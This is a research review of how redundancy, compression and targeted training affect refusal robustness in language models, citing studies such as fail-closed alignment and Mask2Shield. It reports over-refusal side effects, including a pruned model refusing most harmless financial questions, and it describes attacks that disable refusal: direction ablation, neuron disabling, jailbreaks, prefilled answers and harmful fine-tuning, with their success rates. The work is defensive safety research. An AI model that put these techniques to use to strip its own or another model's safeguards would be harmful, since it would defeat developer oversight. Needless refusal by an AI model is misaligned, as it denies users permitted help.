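Distillation seems to have a broader effect. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* studied student models that kept their original size. After distillation, attacks on Gemma-2-2B succeeded 16.9% of the time in high-resource languages, up from 2.9%, and 25.3% of the time in low-resource ones, up from 7.2%. Since safety fell sharply in both groups, unfamiliar languages cannot be the main reason. Llama-3-8B became slightly safer in Swahili and Javanese, which were absent from the distillation data, though its overall change was not statistically significant.

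### Surviving damage and handling new inputs

A model can withstand ablation without handling unfamiliar inputs well, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model has two heads that can each trigger a refusal, and both respond to the word "weapon". It still refuses when one head is ablated, but not when a harmful request omits the word. A second model has a single head that responds to harmful intent, so it refuses the reworded request but stops refusing if that head is ablated.

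Coalson and Hong's results suggest that this happens in practice, since how well a model withstood the removal of a refusal direction was a poor predictor of how well it resisted jailbreaks. Four models are too few to show that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated, but the results are a reason not to use one to predict the other.

There is also evidence that tampering and distribution shift share a mechanism. Coalson and Hong found that jailbreaks weakened the same direction whose removal disabled refusal, and the study of low-resource languages found a weakened harmfulness signal. An unusual input can therefore have some of the same effect as tampering, and a model with little margin would be vulnerable to both. Redundancy would help only if the backups still received a usable signal from the new input.

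Researchers could test whether compressed models break more easily under distribution shift by giving an original model and its compressed version the same harmful requests in familiar and unfamiliar forms, including other languages, long documents and unusual formats. Long documents should be tested separately because developers have the most reason to quantize the key-value cache when inputs are long. Each harmful request would need a harmless counterpart in the same form, so that researchers could distinguish a safety failure from a general loss of understanding.

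The decisive test would be to block the refusal backups in the original model and leave everything else at full precision. If the original then failed on the same unfamiliar requests as the compressed model, and restoring the backups in the compressed model fixed those failures, lost redundancy would be the likely cause. If blocking the backups made no difference, the compressed model's failures would need another explanation, such as a weaker main signal or a shortcut learned in distillation.

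## When can less redundancy make a model safer?

Redundancy protects all of a model's behaviors, including those its developers want to remove. If several components can support a refusal, several may also be able to help the model produce instructions for making a weapon. Compression that removes this redundancy might therefore make some models safer.

Some evidence suggests that less redundancy can make a model safer. Distillation can produce a new model that lacks an ability the original had only suppressed, and targeted pruning can weaken a model's ability to write harmful answers. Ordinary pruning is much less reliable because it does not distinguish between hazardous abilities and refusal.

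### How an unwanted ability survives removal

Self-repair can preserve an ability that a developer is trying to remove. Suppose a main group of heads adds 5 to the score of a dangerous answer, and a backup group adds 1 while the main group is intact and 4 when it is missing. Removing the main group lowers the total only from 6 to 4, so the model may still give the answer. The developer would have to remove the backups too, but Gong and colleagues showed that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model.

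An ability can also return through later training. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) pruned neurons that represented important concepts in models trained to label names in text. After retraining, the models regained their original performance, and the concepts had spread to other neurons, which represented a mixture of old and new concepts. The practical result is similar to self-repair, although self-repair happens without any change to the weights.

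Unlearning has the same weakness. It often suppresses an ability without erasing it, so a little fine-tuning, or sometimes just quantization, can bring it back.

### Distillation after unlearning

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can behave as if it had never learned something and still relearn it unusually fast. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two models behaved almost identically.

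When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The third model and the formerly bilingual one had the same teacher and behaved almost identically, so the difference must come from what remained in the formerly bilingual model's weights. A similar experiment with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted abilities, gave the same result.

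Developers normally don't have a model that never learned the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues applied three existing unlearning methods to the original model and distilled each result into a randomly initialized student of the same size. The students relearned the unwanted abilities more slowly than the unlearned models did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The quality of the unlearning mattered. In arithmetic, the weakest combination used a teacher that kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still had 6.8% on the unwanted multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best teacher.

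Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They replaced its weights $\theta$ with

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the original is lost and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. Distillation then restores the wanted behaviour.

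To score the result, they fine-tuned each model on the unwanted task and measured its performance $P$ afterwards:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

If accuracy on the unwanted task reaches 80% in the unlearned model, 20% in the model trained on filtered data and 35% in the repaired model, the robustness is 0.75. More damage made the model more robust but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the model trained on filtered data while using 60–80% as much computation.

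The evidence is weaker for a realistic model. On questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, the method made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to relearning. But it lowered general knowledge scores by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on.

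The benefit in these experiments seems to come from starting with weights that never held the ability. The experiments do not show that fewer components make a model safer, because the students had the same architecture as their teachers and nobody measured their backup components. Students such as Minitron and DistilGPT2 start with layers copied from their teachers, so they may inherit some of what a student with new weights would not.

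A suppressed ability and a dormant backup for refusal both barely affect the teacher's outputs, so distillation does little to transfer either to the student. It might therefore remove the spare capacity that protects refusal along with the hazardous ability, even if the student refuses exactly as often as its teacher.

### Pruning the ability to write harmful answers

Targeted pruning is meant to remove a hazardous ability directly. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. They set these weights to zero in three chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The pruned weights made up 0.0005–0.001% of each model, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the smallest.

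The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers under jailbreaks. With refusal also disabled, they often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer, so increased refusal was not the only reason for the drop. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

Different kinds of harmful output seem to depend partly on the same weights. Pruning weights identified from requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. This overlap makes harmful output easier to remove than if each kind had its own mechanism.

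Training for safety seems to produce much of this concentration. Orgad and colleagues pruned successive versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness they achieved without lowering accuracy on trivia questions by more than 5 points. In both tests they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, and in the second they also disabled refusal.

| Stage of training | Reduction in harmfulness | Reduction with refusal disabled |
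|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.1% | – |
| After further training on text | 46.4% | – |
| After training on long texts | 70.4% | – |
| After training on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After training on preferred answers | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The last column is better evidence that harmful generation itself became easier to separate, because extra refusals cannot explain those results. The last three versions also started with similar harmfulness scores in that test. The big change came when the model was trained to prefer good answers over bad ones. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, the reduction in the same test was only 12.2%.

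The OLMo stages differ in more than their safety training, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. Model size also matters. In the Qwen2.5 family, the researchers could not separate harmful generation from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, but they could separate them well at 14 and 32 billion.

Some of what supports harmful answers survived pruning. When the researchers spared the highest-ranked weights and pruned the next group instead, harmfulness also fell, though by less, so the highest-ranked weights are not the only ones that support harmful answers. When a prompt contained 256 invented examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests, the pruned Llama-3.1-8B still scored 0.24 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 before pruning. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

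Pruning did not erase the underlying knowledge either. Fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful generation, although some of the new answers looked like harmful instructions but had no useful content. Fine-tuning on harmless data had less effect. The pruned Llama scored 0.04 afterward, compared with 0.30 for an unpruned model given the same training. Targeted pruning may therefore protect better against accidental damage from later training than against someone who deliberately retrains the model.

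Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, also removed parameters associated with unsafe behaviour. They report that four types of jailbreak succeeded against Mistral-7B 46–54% of the time before pruning, and 0.7%, 13.5%, 17.5% and 21.8% of the time afterwards.

### Does ordinary pruning help?

Both of those methods look for harmful behaviour before pruning, but ordinary pruning may sometimes help without that step. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) combined 225 harmful tasks with ten jailbreak prompts and tested three 7-billion-parameter models. They used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers, without retraining.

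Llama-2 Chat improved most, with an average increase of 8.5% in its refusal rate. Its resistance peaked at 20% pruning, but at 30% it did worse than the unpruned model. Vicuna also improved with up to 20% pruning, while Mistral, initially the least safe of the three, hardly changed.

A loss of ability does not explain the improvement well. Hasan and colleagues counted failed attempts to comply as successful jailbreaks, so only real refusals could improve the result. At 20% pruning, Llama-2 Chat's score on a broad knowledge test fell by less than 1 point. They suggest that pruned models are less distracted by the story surrounding a harmful request, but they did not test whether the models had lost redundancy. The pruned models could also refuse more harmless requests and still score well on a knowledge test.

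The improvement was much smaller on another set of harmful requests, where the original model already refused 5,699 of 5,720. The model refused 5,706 with 20% of its attention weights removed and 5,695 with 30% removed. In a test of automatically generated attacks, the success rate fell from 4 out of 10 to zero at 30% pruning but returned to 4 out of 10 at 40%. With ten requests per version, this test is weak evidence of a benefit.

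Later results are mixed. Yang and colleagues removed 25% of the weights from three reasoning models using two methods. On a six-point scale, average harmfulness fell by 0.04–0.22 in the two distilled models and rose by 0.08–0.20 in QwQ-32B. The small decreases came mostly from failed attempts to answer, not more refusals.

Heavier pruning has looked worse for safety. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed half the weights of two Llama models. When they pruned with Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions, the success rate of prompts with adversarial endings rose from 9% to 24% in Llama-2 and from 1% to 13% in Llama-3. Llama-2's rate on plain harmful requests barely changed, from 16% to 17%. They counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success, so some successes may have been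 useless replies.

Chhabra and Khalili also found that refusal still depended on a single direction in every compressed model they tested. Pruning therefore did not remove this point of failure, even when it changed how often the models refused. In vision-language models, Elluru and colleagues found that pruning sharply reduced genuine refusals.

Mild pruning can thus make some models safer, but developers cannot count on it.

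### Small circuits are easier to check and to break

Less redundancy could also improve safety by making a model easier to understand. A researcher who finds one mechanism for a behaviour may miss its backups, and checking every combination of components becomes impossible as circuits grow. A circuit with 13 connections has $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ subsets, while one with 400 has $2^{400}$, far too many to test.

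In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained models to concentrate a chosen behaviour in a smaller circuit. The method first cuts the 30% of connections that seem least important. It then trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's outputs. If task accuracy falls by more than 5 points or perplexity rises by more than 5%, the method undoes the cut and tries a smaller one. The cuts apply only when the circuit is tested alone, so the full model keeps all its connections.

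Across four simple behaviours and eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, the condensed circuits were smaller than those found by the best standard method in 30 of 32 cases. On average, they were about an eighth of the size. The same search without training found circuits 7.4 times larger than the condensed ones, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

Nineteen of the circuits were small enough for Senthil Kumar to test every subset of their connections. Eleven had no smaller subset that could do the task. The other eight contained unnecessary connections, and in the worst case the method had kept 12 when three were enough. The smallest standard circuit of comparable accuracy had 68 connections, too many for this test.

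The condensed circuits were also easy to break. In those with at most eight connections, cutting any one typically lowered accuracy by at least 5 points, while in the larger standard circuits typically no single cut did so. Cutting the whole condensed circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) and leaving the rest of the model connected lowered accuracy from 99% to 52%, about the same as guessing. Cutting the same number of random connections left it at 98%.

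This second test shows that the rest of the model could not take over, but it does not show that condensation caused the weakness. Testing that would require cutting the same connections in the original model and comparing the damage.

It is hard to make a model both robust and easy to inspect. For example, suppose a behaviour takes ten steps, with one connection for each. Any single cut breaks the behaviour, and there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets of connections to check. With two spare connections for every step, the behaviour survives any single cut, but there are $2^{30}$ subsets to check, or about a billion.

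Developers could try to avoid this trade-off by inspecting a condensed copy and deploying the original. The copies chose the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test examples, so they could be useful guides to normal behaviour, but they would be less useful for finding backups. GPT-2's condensed IOI circuit kept all three name movers but dropped three of the eight backup name movers, probably because backups seem unimportant while the main heads work. Developers who inspect the copy could therefore miss a second route to a hazardous answer in the original.

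None of the four behaviours was a safety behaviour. A small circuit would make a hazardous ability easier to inspect and remove. For refusal, a small circuit would also help inspection, but it would make the safeguard easier to remove.

### Can refusal and hazardous abilities be separated?

Developers want a model's refusal to survive damage, but not its hazardous abilities. Ordinary compression cannot separate the two, because it preserves whatever matters for accuracy on its sample text or for matching a teacher's outputs. Developers would have to treat them differently on purpose, for example by removing a hazardous ability and then training refusal into more of the model, as Dashtbani (2026) attempts in *Addition by Subtraction*.

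Results from Orgad and colleagues suggest that this is at least partly possible. The researchers identified the sets of weights most important for generating harmful answers, refusing to give them, detecting harm and explaining it. Any two of these sets shared less than 3.3% of their combined weights. Models that could no longer write harmful answers could still largely recognize harmful requests and explain the risks.

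But removing one behaviour can change another even when the two depend on separate weights. After the researchers pruned harmful generation, Llama-3.1-8B refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The two Qwen models still answered most of them, but often apologized first. Some of the pruned weights had apparently been suppressing refusal. The researchers also failed to remove harm detection from Llama without damaging its general language ability, so the information used for refusal may depend on components that many other abilities share.

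The compression method also matters. Some weights in an attention head may support refusal while others support a hazardous ability. Pruning individual weights could remove the hazardous ability and preserve refusal, but removing the whole head would damage both.

Nobody seems to have tested whether refusal and hazardous abilities share backup components. Researchers could disable the backups for a hazardous ability, then disable the main components for refusal and measure how well refusal recovers. If it recovered less well than in the original model, removing the backups would have made refusal more fragile, even if the model still refused normally with its main refusal components intact.

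## Can redundancy be trained into refusal?

Several research teams have trained models to keep refusing after they lose the parts that refusal depended on. After targeted damage, models with this training gave harmful answers to only a few percent of requests, while the same models without it did so for most. So fragile refusal isn't inherent to transformers. But a model that withstands the loss of many neurons may still fail when it loses a single direction, and there is little evidence on whether trained redundancy survives later fine-tuning.

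### Training with parts switched off

Ordinary safety training rewards refusal with the whole model intact. Once one mechanism produces refusals, further training does little to create a second. The methods below instead disable the parts of the model that refusal relies on, train the model to refuse without them, and restore them at the end.

Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal exceeds 7, and one group of neurons supplies a signal of 10 for harmful requests. If that group is disabled during training, training has to raise the signal from other neurons, say to 8. When the group is restored, the total signal is 18, and the model still refuses if it loses either source.

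The same example shows how this training can cause needless refusals. A harmless question about killing a computer process might trigger half the signal of a harmful request. Before training, it would produce 5 and the model would answer, but after training it would produce 9 and the model would refuse. Each method therefore also trains the model on harmless requests so that it keeps answering them.

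### Fail-closed alignment

A fail-open lock opens when the power fails, and a fail-closed lock stays shut. Coalson and Hong call ordinary refusal fail-open because a model that loses one refusal direction usually complies. Their alternative, fail-closed alignment, repeats three steps for ten rounds:

1. Find a direction that the current model needs in order to refuse, and add it to a list.
2. Remove every direction on the list from the residual stream, at all layers and token positions.
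3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests in this condition, and to answer harmless requests as the original model did, with nothing removed.

In round $k$, the second step replaces each residual stream vector $h$ with

$$P_k(h) = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h,$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all the directions on the list. Take a vector $h = (3, 4, 5)$ and two listed directions, $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Together they span the first two coordinates, so the result is $(0, 0, 5)$.

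Removing the two directions one after the other would not work, because they overlap. Removing the first gives $(0, 4, 5)$, and removing the second from that gives $(-1.92, 1.44, 5)$, which again has a component along the first direction. The model could use this remaining component to refuse, so a new mechanism would be less necessary.

The loss for the third step has two parts. For a harmful request $x$ with the refusal $y$ as its target, the first part is

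$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, P_k),$$

which is small when the model gives each token of the refusal a high probability despite the removal. For harmless requests, the second part measures how far the model has drifted from the original, $\theta_0$:

$$L_{\text{util}} = \sum_t D_{KL}\bigl(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \parallel p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr).$$

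Training minimizes $L_{\text{safe}} + \lambda L_{\text{util}}$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless requests that Gemma2-2B answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, but it also raised the average attack success rate from 0.1% to 1.8%. Coalson and Hong chose $\lambda = 1$.

Each round uses 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 that only look dangerous. The target answers normally come from the original model. When the researchers used prewritten answers from other sources, more attacks succeeded and the model refused harmless requests more often. They suspect that the model was learning the style of those sources along with the refusals.

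### Results against jailbreaks

Coalson and Hong tested five models against six types of jailbreak. Attacks on the treated models succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with about 28% for the untreated models and 2.1–11.1% for four other training-based defences. They optimized three of the six attacks against each defended model, which is a much stronger test than reusing prompts written for the original.

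The closest competitor was latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist. It averaged 2.1%, and the difference of 0.44 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.051). In the table comparing the two methods, compliance is the share of 50 harmless but dangerous-looking requests that the model answered.

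| Model | Attack success, untreated | Fail-closed | Latent adversarial | Compliance, untreated | Fail-closed | Latent adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 72% | 46% | 10% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 98% | 92% | 60% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 98% | 88% | 76% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 3.2% | 100% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 94% | 96% | 86% |

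Fail-closed alignment's clearer advantage is that it causes fewer needless refusals. It still made four of the five models refuse more of these harmless requests, and average compliance fell from 92% to 80%. Coalson and Hong's headline compliance figure of 88.5% is higher because it also includes ordinary instructions, which the models nearly always follow.

The worst result was on Gemma2-9B, where a jailbreak that rearranges the words of a request succeeded 21.5% of the time. This was far below the untreated model's 82%, but two of the other defences reduced the success rate to zero.

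Llama3-8B also remained vulnerable when the researchers supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. It continued with harmful content 83.5–87.5% of the time, while the same attack succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on the two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B. Llama3-8B had the lowest average attack success rate in the main test, so a model can resist jailbreak prompts very well and still fail once a harmful answer has begun.

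The defence also failed more often under repeated attempts. With up to 7,200 random variations of each request, attacks eventually succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama2-7B and 12% of those to Gemma2-2B, compared with 98% and 82% for the untreated models.

### Do the learned directions back each other up?

The best evidence that fail-closed training creates redundancy comes from Llama3-8B. After training, Coalson and Hong removed all ten listed directions at once, and the model gave harmful answers to only 1% of requests. They also trained a variant by removing only the newest direction in each round. When they removed that variant's ten directions, it gave harmful answers to 97% of requests.

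The variant had learned several directions that could each cause refusals when strengthened, but they did not provide real redundancy. In each round, the variant could fall back on a direction from an earlier round. Keeping the earlier directions disabled prevented that fallback.

If the model can refuse with all ten directions removed, it must have at least one other way to refuse, but the 1% result does not show that it has ten backups. It was trained to refuse with exactly those directions removed, and only the first five were clearly active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in some way that a direction does not capture.

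A harder test is to find a new direction in the finished model and remove it. After this, Llama3-8B gave harmful answers to 17% of requests, compared with 93% for the untreated model. Removing that one new direction still did more damage than removing all ten old ones. The other three models that Coalson and Hong tested this way gave harmful answers to at most 1.5% of requests.

The directions are not independent under attack either. On Llama3-8B, two types of jailbreak weakened the first two directions by 53–58% and the next three by 25–45%, while a third type weakened all five by 10–15%. Coalson and Hong emphasize that no attack completely suppressed all of them, which may be why the model kept refusing. But the directions weakened together, so they share a cause of failure.

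### Spreading refusal across neurons

Other methods disable neurons instead of directions. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced Distributed Safety Alignment, which keeps 8,000 MLP neurons that support refusal switched off throughout training and randomly switches off 15% of the others at each step.

The random part is dropout, which is meant to stop refusal from settling into another small group of neurons once the original group is unavailable. Training divides the output of each remaining neuron by 0.85 to keep the average signal the same. For example, a neuron with an output of 0.85 contributes 1.0 when it is on and zero when it is off, which averages to 0.85.

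The model trains on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with normal answers, with some neurons disabled in both cases. All neurons are active again after training, so the finished model takes no more compute to run.

Xie and colleagues then searched each finished model for the neurons that supported refusal and disabled them. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests received harmful answers afterward.

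| Model | Untreated | Ordinary safety training | SafeNeuron | Distributed Safety Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 248 | 175 | 137 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 252 | 203 | 151 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 18 |

SafeNeuron, an earlier defence, freezes the weights of safety-related neurons and trains the rest of the model to refuse. The frozen neurons stay active during training. If they already produce a refusal, training does little to teach the other neurons to refuse, which may explain why SafeNeuron helped less.

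But most of the drop from 183 to 9 harmful answers in Qwen2.5-7B came from the rest of the training recipe, not from disabling neurons. When Xie and colleagues trained the same model without disabling any neurons, or with only one of the two kinds of disabling, harmful answers already fell to between 21 and 38. Disabling neurons in both ways lowered the count further, to 9.

The low count was not due to a broken model. After the damage, Qwen2.5-7B still answered every harmless request in the test, and its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 80.7% to 81.8%. It also kept refusing after two successive rounds of targeted damage, with different neurons taking over each time. This resembles self-repair, although the researchers did not measure how much each neuron's contribution changed.

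The method was less successful in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images. After targeted damage, it gave harmful responses to 231 of 313 unsafe images, compared with 243 before the training. Even without damage, it gave harmful responses to 182.

### Fixed, growing and moving targets

A fixed target is simple, but refusal may move during training and become concentrated somewhere else. Three other methods deal with this problem differently.

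In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests while a fixed set of MLP neurons was disabled. For harmless requests, they kept all neurons active and trained each model to match complete answers from a frozen copy of the original. After targeted damage, ten models without this training gave harmful answers to between 80 and 279 of 313 requests, while the trained versions did so for between 1 and 44.

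Addition by Subtraction also chooses its neurons once, but disables them gradually, starting with the most important. Dashtbani reasoned that disabling them all at once would leave a model that hardly refuses and has lost some general ability, which would make it harder to retrain. Preference training then teaches the damaged model to favour safe answers over harmful ones.

In a test on Gemma-2-2B, gradual disabling did work better. After targeted damage, the model trained this way had a harmfulness score of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 when training had disabled everything at the start. Disabling everything at first and gradually restoring it resulted in a score of 0.31.

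*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used while a developer fine-tunes a model for some other task. It trains the model to refuse both with and without a set of target neurons, and an extra loss term keeps the model's outputs similar in the two conditions. The method updates the set of target neurons every 200 training steps.

Learning the task can conflict with learning to refuse. If the updates for the two goals point in opposing directions, NeuronGuard picks one at random and removes the part that works against the other. For example, if the task update is $(2, 1)$ and the safety update is $(-1, 0)$, removing the conflicting part of the task update leaves $(0, 1)$, which no longer undoes the safety update.

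| Method | What training disables | Does the target change? | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed alignment | All listed refusal directions | Grows by one direction per round | About twice the computation of ordinary fine-tuning per update, for ten rounds |
| Distributed Safety Alignment | 8,000 MLP neurons and a random 15% of the rest | Main set fixed, random set changes at every step | 14.6 minutes and 61 GB of memory |
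| Mask2Shield | One set of MLP neurons, while the model learns to refuse | No | Under an hour on one graphics processor for most models |
| Addition by Subtraction | A growing share of one set of MLP neurons | Set fixed, share grows | Memory for a second, frozen copy of the model |
| NeuronGuard | 5% of the neurons in each layer | Every 200 steps | Same order of magnitude as ordinary fine-tuning |

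The amounts of computing the five methods need are not directly comparable, because the models, hardware and amounts of data differ. All five need much less than the original training of a language model, and none slows the finished model down. Testing can take more computing than the defence itself. Coalson and Hong used about 6% of their computing time for training and 80% for generating jailbreaks.

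It is less clear whether the target needs to change. Gao and colleagues report that a neuron-disabling attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 4% of the time when the target was updated and 29% when it was fixed. But their fixed version also used SafeNeuron's method of choosing neurons, so the result does not isolate the effect of updating. Mask2Shield and Addition by Subtraction both worked well with a target chosen only once.

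If training stops disabling the old target when it updates to a new one, refusal could move back and forth between two groups without becoming redundant. This is roughly what happened in Coalson and Hong's variant that disabled only the newest direction. Gao and colleagues tested an attack that repeatedly disables whatever refusal relies on next, and report that NeuronGuard withstood it.

### Is disabling the important part?

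A model might withstand damage better just because it has had more safety training. Repeating the training with nothing disabled, and again with random neurons disabled, tests this possibility. Ying and colleagues ran both controls on three models, and Dashtbani ran them on one. The first three rows of the table give the number of harmful answers to 313 requests after targeted damage, and the last row gives a harmfulness score.

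| Model and method | Untreated | Nothing disabled | Random neurons disabled | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mask2Shield | 253 | 220 | 209 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Mask2Shield | 260 | 225 | 217 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Mask2Shield | 236 | 120 | 103 | 7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Addition by Subtraction | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

These are the cleanest results in favour of training with parts disabled. The random controls disabled as many neurons as the full method, so training a model to tolerate damage in general is not enough. The training has to disable parts that refusal uses.

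The results seem to conflict with those for Distributed Safety Alignment, where training with nothing disabled achieved most of the gain. The training recipes may explain the difference. Mask2Shield used only 600 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, a very low learning rate and a loss that holds the model close to the original. Even with nothing disabled, heavier training could change refusal enough to make it hard to remove.

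Small differences between methods deserve little weight, because automated graders make mistakes. When Ying and colleagues disabled 10% of the neurons they examined in a defended Llama-3.2-1B, one grader classified 16 of the model's 313 replies as harmful, while another rated none of them valid. The main Mask2Shield results came from a different grader, but a gap of five or ten answers could still be mostly noise.

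### Protection against other kinds of damage

Redundancy among neurons does not guarantee redundancy among directions, since many neurons can write to the same direction. Xie and colleagues found that after Distributed Safety Alignment, Qwen2.5-7B could lose its main refusal neurons with little effect. But removing its refusal direction still led to harmful answers to 289 of 313 requests, compared with 299 before the training. In Llama-3.2-3B, the training reduced the number of harmful answers after this removal from 133 to 17.

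Addition by Subtraction carried over better. Dashtbani found that it lowered the harmfulness score of all four models tested after they lost a refusal direction.

| Model | Untreated | After Addition by Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.70 | 0.09 |

It is unclear why the two methods gave different results. Preference training might change refusal more deeply than training on example answers does, or Qwen2.5-7B might be unusually hard to protect. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same models.

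Training against the loss of directions can also protect against the loss of neurons. Disabling enough safety-related neurons to raise the attack success rate to 85% reduced general accuracy by less than 8% in most of Coalson and Hong's models before fail-closed training, but by about 19% after it. For the trained Llama3-8B, the attack success rate reached only 78%, even after the model lost nearly 25% of its accuracy. An attacker would therefore have to sacrifice more of a model's ability to make it harmful.

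The training sometimes also helps against ordinary jailbreaks, which don't alter the model itself. Dashtbani tested ten ways of rewording harmful requests, none of which appeared in the training data. Compliance fell from 69% to 27% in Qwen-3-4B and from 53% to 33% in Llama-3.2-3B. Some of this drop may not be due to redundancy, since the training also included extra examples of safe answers.

### Needless refusals and lost ability

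The loss term for harmless requests is essential. When Ying and colleagues left it out, resistance to targeted damage stayed high, but between 27 and 73 of 100 answers to mathematics problems contained refusal wording, compared with none when the term was included.

Dashtbani found little increase in needless refusals. Out of 100 harmless requests that looked dangerous, refusals rose from 2 to 4 in Gemma-2-2B, stayed at 4 in Llama-3.2-3B, and fell in the other two models. However, the models had been trained on 150 requests from the same set of 250. Coalson and Hong also trained on 200 requests from this set and tested on 50 others. Both tests may underestimate how often the models would refuse other kinds of harmless request.

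Effects on general ability vary by model. With Mask2Shield, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 60% to 64% in Qwen2.5-3B but fell from 33% to 26% in Gemma-7B. Compared with fine-tuning without a defence, NeuronGuard lowered accuracy on these problems from 65% to 58% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 65% to 62% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Distributed Safety Alignment raised the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B from 74% to 81%. Redundancy in refusal is unlikely to be the reason, because the harmless part of the training included reasoning problems, and the ordinary safety training used for comparison also raised the score, to 78%.

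### How hard were the tests?

A defence can look strong if the attack targets only the parts that were disabled in training, because the model was trained to work without them. Most of these studies avoided that mistake. Ying and colleagues searched for refusal neurons again in each defended model. They also trained four models separately and tested them with a second attack that chooses neurons differently. That attack succeeded on at most 6% of one set of harmful requests, compared with a reported average of 96% for untreated models.

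Dashtbani also ran the attack for three times the usual number of rounds. The harmfulness score rose from 0.11 to 0.25 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.13 to 0.29 in Qwen-3-4B. Both scores stayed well below the untreated models' scores of about 0.8, but they more than doubled, so results from the standard attack overstate the protection.

An adaptive attack should also exploit how the defence works. Rerunning an existing attack on a defended model is only part of this, because the attack's settings were chosen for ordinary models. Ying and colleagues deliberately left those settings unchanged, which makes the comparison fair but may miss an attack tuned to Mask2Shield.

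Gao and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee as well, but it depends on strong assumptions. If an attacker can exploit each of $s$ safety neurons with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, the chance of exploiting at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-\alpha)^s.$$

With 100 neurons and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is 63%. If the defence leaves the attacker only half of the neurons, the figure falls to about 40%. But neurons that share inputs or write to the same direction can fail together, which violates the independence assumption. The calculation also assumes that the attacker cannot use the disabled neurons, although they work again in the finished model. The experiments are therefore better evidence for NeuronGuard than the guarantee is.

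### Does it survive fine-tuning?

Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, so whether redundancy survives fine-tuning is an important test for open models. Dashtbani excluded fine-tuning meant to remove safety, and Ying and colleagues limited their attacks to disabling neurons. NeuronGuard shows that redundancy can be built in while a model learns a new task, but not that it would last if someone else fine-tuned the model later.

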